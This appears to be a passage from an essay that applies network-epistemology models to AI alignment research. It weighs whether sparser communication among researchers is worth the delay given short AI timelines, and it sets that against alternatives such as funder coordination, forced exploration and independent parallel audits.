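Still, a single density figure would hide the pattern of links. Two groups of ten researchers, with full sharing inside each group and one link between them, would have 91 of 190 possible links, a density of 48%. Twenty researchers with 91 links scattered evenly would have the same density, but bad news would spread through them differently. If all twenty shared everything, they would fail at most 5.3% of the time. If the two groups were separate and faced a hard problem, both would abandon the better option only about 1.2% of the time, but exactly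 one would do so about 20% of the time. The single link might then bring that group back to the better option.

Safety and ethics researchers don't give each other this kind of insurance, because they are mostly not choosing between the same options. Roytburg and Miller call the two groups' empirical standards "almost entirely disjoint". Safety researchers attack a model to provoke dangerous failures, while ethics researchers audit its effects on different groups of people. An ethics researcher who never hears that a safety method has failed won't keep testing it, since she wasn't going to use it anyway. But the lack of contact between the two groups does block the exchange of useful techniques, such as interpretability tools that could help find the source of a model's bias. Alignment researchers who might share the same mistake therefore communicate closely, while people who could correct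 or help one another have little contact.

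## Whether slower but more reliable agreement would be worth its cost

Suppose a group of alignment researchers did meet the conditions: the question is hard, the group is small, and nothing else keeps its members from settling on one agenda too early. Sparse communication would then make them more likely to agree on the better agenda. Whether they should communicate less also depends on how much a right answer is worth to them and how much they lose while they wait.

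### What eight percentage points buy

At Zollman's original settings, a cycle of ten researchers finds the better option in 97% of runs and a complete network in 89%. But researchers who settle on the wrong option lose very little, because the better one succeeds only once more per thousand trials. In the long run, the cycle's advantage is worth

0.08 × 0.001 = 0.00008

or 8 additional successes per 100,000 trials. Even a network that never failed would gain only 11.

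A larger payoff gap means each mistake loses more successes, but it also makes mistakes rarer. Sparse communication prevents the most mistakes when the gap is small and each mistake loses the least. At a gap of 0.01, the cycle's lead is under 2 percentage points, which amounts to fewer than 20 extra successes per 100,000 trials. At 0.025, the lead has disappeared.

The cycle's slowness also reduces the number of successes. A researcher who starts out favouring the old option has log-odds of about −1.4 on average, and each batch of the new option she sees raises them by about 0.008. In a complete network of ten, she sees 5 to 10 such batches per round and changes her mind after roughly 17 to 35 rounds. In a cycle, with one or two neighbours testing the new option, she needs about 90 to 170. Half the researchers start out favouring the old option, so the cycle adds something like 50 rounds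 with the worse option per researcher, averaged over the whole community.

Each of those rounds loses one success, while the cycle's greater reliability later gains 0.08 successes per round. By this rough estimate, the cycle produces more successes overall only after about 600 rounds, or 600,000 trials per researcher. At a gap of 0.0001, learning takes a hundred times as long, and the cycle needs about 60,000 rounds to make up for its losses. In a community of 100, agreement takes 1,977 rounds in a cycle and 20 in a complete network, and the cycle has to make up for that delay with a lead in reliability of less than one point.

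The delay can still be worth it. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran Kummerfeld and Zollman's model with agents who rarely explored, the cycle did better, even though the model's scoring penalises slow learning.

### Small differences today, large ones later

In the drug example, the smaller the payoff gap, the harder it is to tell the drugs apart and the less patients lose if clinicians choose the wrong one. Alignment researchers can't count on this, because two agendas could do almost equally well on tests of current models even though only one of them would keep a far more capable system under control.

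Suppose choosing the better agenda would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, even though the two agendas' success rates on today's tests differ by only 0.1 points. Making the community 8 points more likely to settle on the better agenda would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 points. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that reduction would justify a good deal of delay.

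This calculation assumes that today's tests rank the agendas correctly. If they do so with probability q, the benefit shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1, so at q = 0.6 it falls from 0.4 points to 0.08. It could shrink further if the two kinds of mistake have different costs. An agenda that does well on today's tests and fails later might be especially dangerous, because developers would trust it. If wrongly choosing that agenda costs 1.5 times as much as wrongly rejecting one that really is better, the expected benefit at q = 0.6 is zero:

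0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0

Wu and O'Connor give a medical example of how test results can differ from a treatment's eventual value. Physicians find that a new drug is worse than the old one and stop studying it, but it would have been very beneficial in combination with another therapy. More trials of the drug alone would only make them more confident in dropping it. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) acknowledge a related limitation of such models. They assume that people can compare solutions directly, whereas some long-term costs and benefits of real solutions "can only be guessed at".

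Separating the two quantities weakens the case for sparse communication in another way. A clinician would fail her patient by prescribing the drug she thinks is worse, so it makes sense that she never does. But an alignment researcher harms nobody by testing an agenda she doubts. If the real benefit comes later, today's trials serve to inform a later choice, and a sensible group would keep dividing its trials among the options until it had to choose. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification. Such a group keeps getting evidence about every option, so its members have no reason to withhold any of it.

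Researchers may still abandon an unpopular agenda because they need publications or a grant soon. In that case the problem is their incentives, and hiding colleagues' results is a roundabout way to fix it.

A model that separated test results from eventual value would need two numbers for each option, its success rate on tests and its value once developers rely on it. Agents would see only the test results, while the modeller would score the community by eventual value. The modeller would have to specify how closely the two are related and whether the relation weakens as AI systems become more capable. Agents would also need their own rewards, such as publications, since these influence what researchers work on. The model would also need a deadline for the community's choice, or some other penalty for delay.

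### Deadlines

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the time may be very short. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

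Their main evidence is a November report by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the report concerns only the automation of AI research and gives no reason to think that AI superhuman at AI research would soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

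*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability is 33 times the length implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times the length implied by Google's. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that even fully automating well-specified tasks wouldn't cause a sudden jump in progress, because people would still have to do the work that is hard to specify.

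The sceptics' caution has a poor recent record, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Without a single date to plan around, a research community can still ask how well slow agreement would work if either came early.

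In the earlier example of two agendas whose projects succeed 60% and 50% of the time, a researcher who starts undecided needs results from about 57 projects in the better agenda to reach a credence of 0.99. Ten groups that all work on that agenda, each finishing four projects per six-month round, would produce 40 results per round. In a complete network, every group sees all 40 and needs two rounds, or one year. In a cycle, each group sees 12 and needs five rounds, or two and a half years. If they started in December 2026, the groups would settle the question around the end of 2027 in the complete network and in the middle of 2029 in the cycle.

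Even a modest risk of running out of time can cancel the cycle's advantage. Let p be the chance that the deadline comes after the complete network has settled but before the cycle has, and suppose that an unsettled community picks the better option half the time. At Zollman's settings, the cycle then succeeds with probability

0.97 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p

which is below the complete network's 0.89 whenever p is more than about 17%. If a majority vote in the unsettled community would be right three times out of four, the limit rises to about 36%.

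Faster experiments would reduce this problem. The AI agents that Wen and colleagues used for research on weak-to-strong supervision made large gains within days. If a round took one week, the difference between two rounds and five would hardly matter. But this helps only with agendas that agents can test quickly, and those tend to be the easy cases that don't need sparse communication.

A short deadline also makes mistakes harder to correct in time. Interest in individual neurons took about three years to revive after much of the field had turned to sparse autoencoders. If researchers wrongly dropped an agenda at the end of 2026 and took as long to return to it, they would resume work around the end of 2029. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, that would probably be too late, so the mistake would be as permanent as in Zollman's model.

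That is a reason to avoid premature agreement, but only a weak reason to prefer the cycle, which also takes time to work. If researchers won't have time to revive a dropped agenda before a deadline, they may not have time to win back their neighbours either.

Alignment researchers also don't always have to agree. Zollman counted a community that was still divided at the end of a run as a failure. But developers can use competing methods together, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and inspecting its internal activity. If both methods are ready when a dangerous system arrives, it doesn't matter much that researchers still disagree about which is better. Agreement matters more when one choice rules out another. For example, a developer can't both penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning and leave that reasoning free of such pressure.

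Lifland and colleagues would rather extend the deadline, and they call for companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. More time would make slow agreement less harmful, but it would also give a community that shares everything more time to return to an agenda it had wrongly dropped.

### Keeping options open while sharing everything

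If delay is what protects a community, the community can postpone its decision and still share all its results. In simulations of noisy collective decisions that weren't bandit problems, *Quantifying the impact of network structure on speed and accuracy* (2019) found that slower decisions were more accurate, but that network structure made little difference among groups that took the same time to decide.

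Rosenstock and colleagues propose that hard fields should rely on persistent or exploratory researchers, or on higher standards of evidence, while everyone continues to see all the data. The mathematics of the 2007 model suggests that a higher standard could work better than a cycle. In a complete network of ten, the most optimistic researcher starts with average odds of 0.111 against the new option, and up to 11% of runs fail because she stops testing once those odds reach 1. If she continues until they reach 19, which is a credence of 0.05, the failure rate can be at most

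0.111 / 19 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%, compared with about 3% for the cycle. Stopping at a credence of about 0.2 would already match the cycle.

Only one researcher has to follow this rule, because the others see her results. The drawback is that she keeps working on the new option for longer when it is worse. At Zollman's settings, bringing her credence down from 0.5 to 0.05 takes about 370 batches on average. In the example with a ten-point gap between agendas, it takes about 36 projects. Those projects need funding, and she has to be willing to spend years on an agenda she thinks will probably fail.

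Exploration needs a similar balance. Suppose that ten researchers share everything but always spend 10% of their trials on the option they think worse. At a gap of 0.001, this would eventually correct mistakes that lose 11 successes per 100,000 trials, but the exploration itself would lose about 10. Exploring at a rate of 1% would lose only 1, for a net gain of about 10, slightly more than the cycle's 8. Recovery would be slow, though. A group whose credences had all fallen to 0.4 would need about 500 rounds to return to even odds. Wu and O'Connor mention strategies that explore more at first and less over time.

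They also ask which of these mechanisms a real scientific community could use, and they reject several. They think encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias would be risky, and that such deep-seated traits would be hard to change. Stubborn scientists can also damage public trust by opposing a sound consensus. They are therefore more cautious about persistence than Rosenstock and colleagues were, although O'Connor co-wrote both papers.

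Their objections to sparse communication are partly practical. Professional bodies could hold fewer conferences, journals could publish more slowly and funders could stop paying for travel, but scientists want to share their work and have many ways to do so. Such measures would also go against the norm that academic research should be public, and could split a field into camps that never reach agreement. Unless researchers know their problem is hard, limiting communication risks slowing everyone down for almost no benefit.

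Wu and O'Connor prefer to let funders coordinate research. A funder could give most of its money to the most promising approach and reserve smaller amounts for others. It could use long-term grants to protect laboratories that study unpopular theories, and compensate researchers for the smaller chance of a discovery. Where experts disagree about what is promising, it could choose among reasonable proposals by lottery.

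Alignment research outside companies might suit this approach, because Coefficient Giving already funds so much of it. A dominant funder can easily keep an unpopular agenda going if it doesn't spend all its money on the agenda it thinks best. Coefficient Giving has much less influence over what AI companies study. Wu and O'Connor see the same difficulty in science generally, since businesses fund 72% of research and development in the United States.

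They therefore also want industry to share its research, perhaps after a fixed period of secrecy so that companies still have a reason to pay for it. In a model by Wu, a small group that reads everyone's results but withholds its own tends to reach the truth more often. The rest of the community has less data and spends longer on unpromising options, and the secretive group learns from that exploration. Withholding results creates diversity, but only the people who withhold them benefit. That would be a bad outcome in alignment research, where other people bear much of the risk if a company's safety methods fail.

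In another of Wu's models, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group. The marginalised researchers see everyone's data and do better, while the dominant group does worse than it would without the bias. The model also applies to a mainstream discipline that undervalues work from another field. Wu and O'Connor reject injustice as a way to promote diversity, and recommend supporting marginalised scholars' work so that the whole community can learn from it. Alignment researchers could apply the lesson by reading more work from outside their own organisations, which would make their network denser.

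Adding sparse communication to these measures may not help. Smaldino and colleagues note that the benefits of different mechanisms aren't simply additive, and several studies have found denser networks preferable when something else already maintains diversity. Groups that don't communicate may also still think alike. Narayanan warns that researchers who rely on the same or similar AI models will come to have similar ideas.

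Permanently sparse communication would be the best choice only in a field where nobody could persuade or pay even one researcher to keep testing an unpopular option, yet somebody could control whose results everyone else reads. Such a field is hard to think of, because an institution with enough power to keep scientists from reading each other's papers could surely fund one of them to keep testing that option.

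Temporary separation is easier to defend. Wu and O'Connor describe how four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked in isolation to produce images of a black hole. Each team developed its own method and tried it on test data before producing an image from the real observations. The teams compared their images only after this, and the similarity of the images was strong evidence that they were accurate, because no team could have copied another's mistake. All the teams were studying the same question, so the separation preserved different ways of testing an answer rather than different theories. Alignment researchers could do the same by having several teams audit one model independently and then publish all their data together. This would help expose a misleading test, and would delay sharing results only until the audits were finished.
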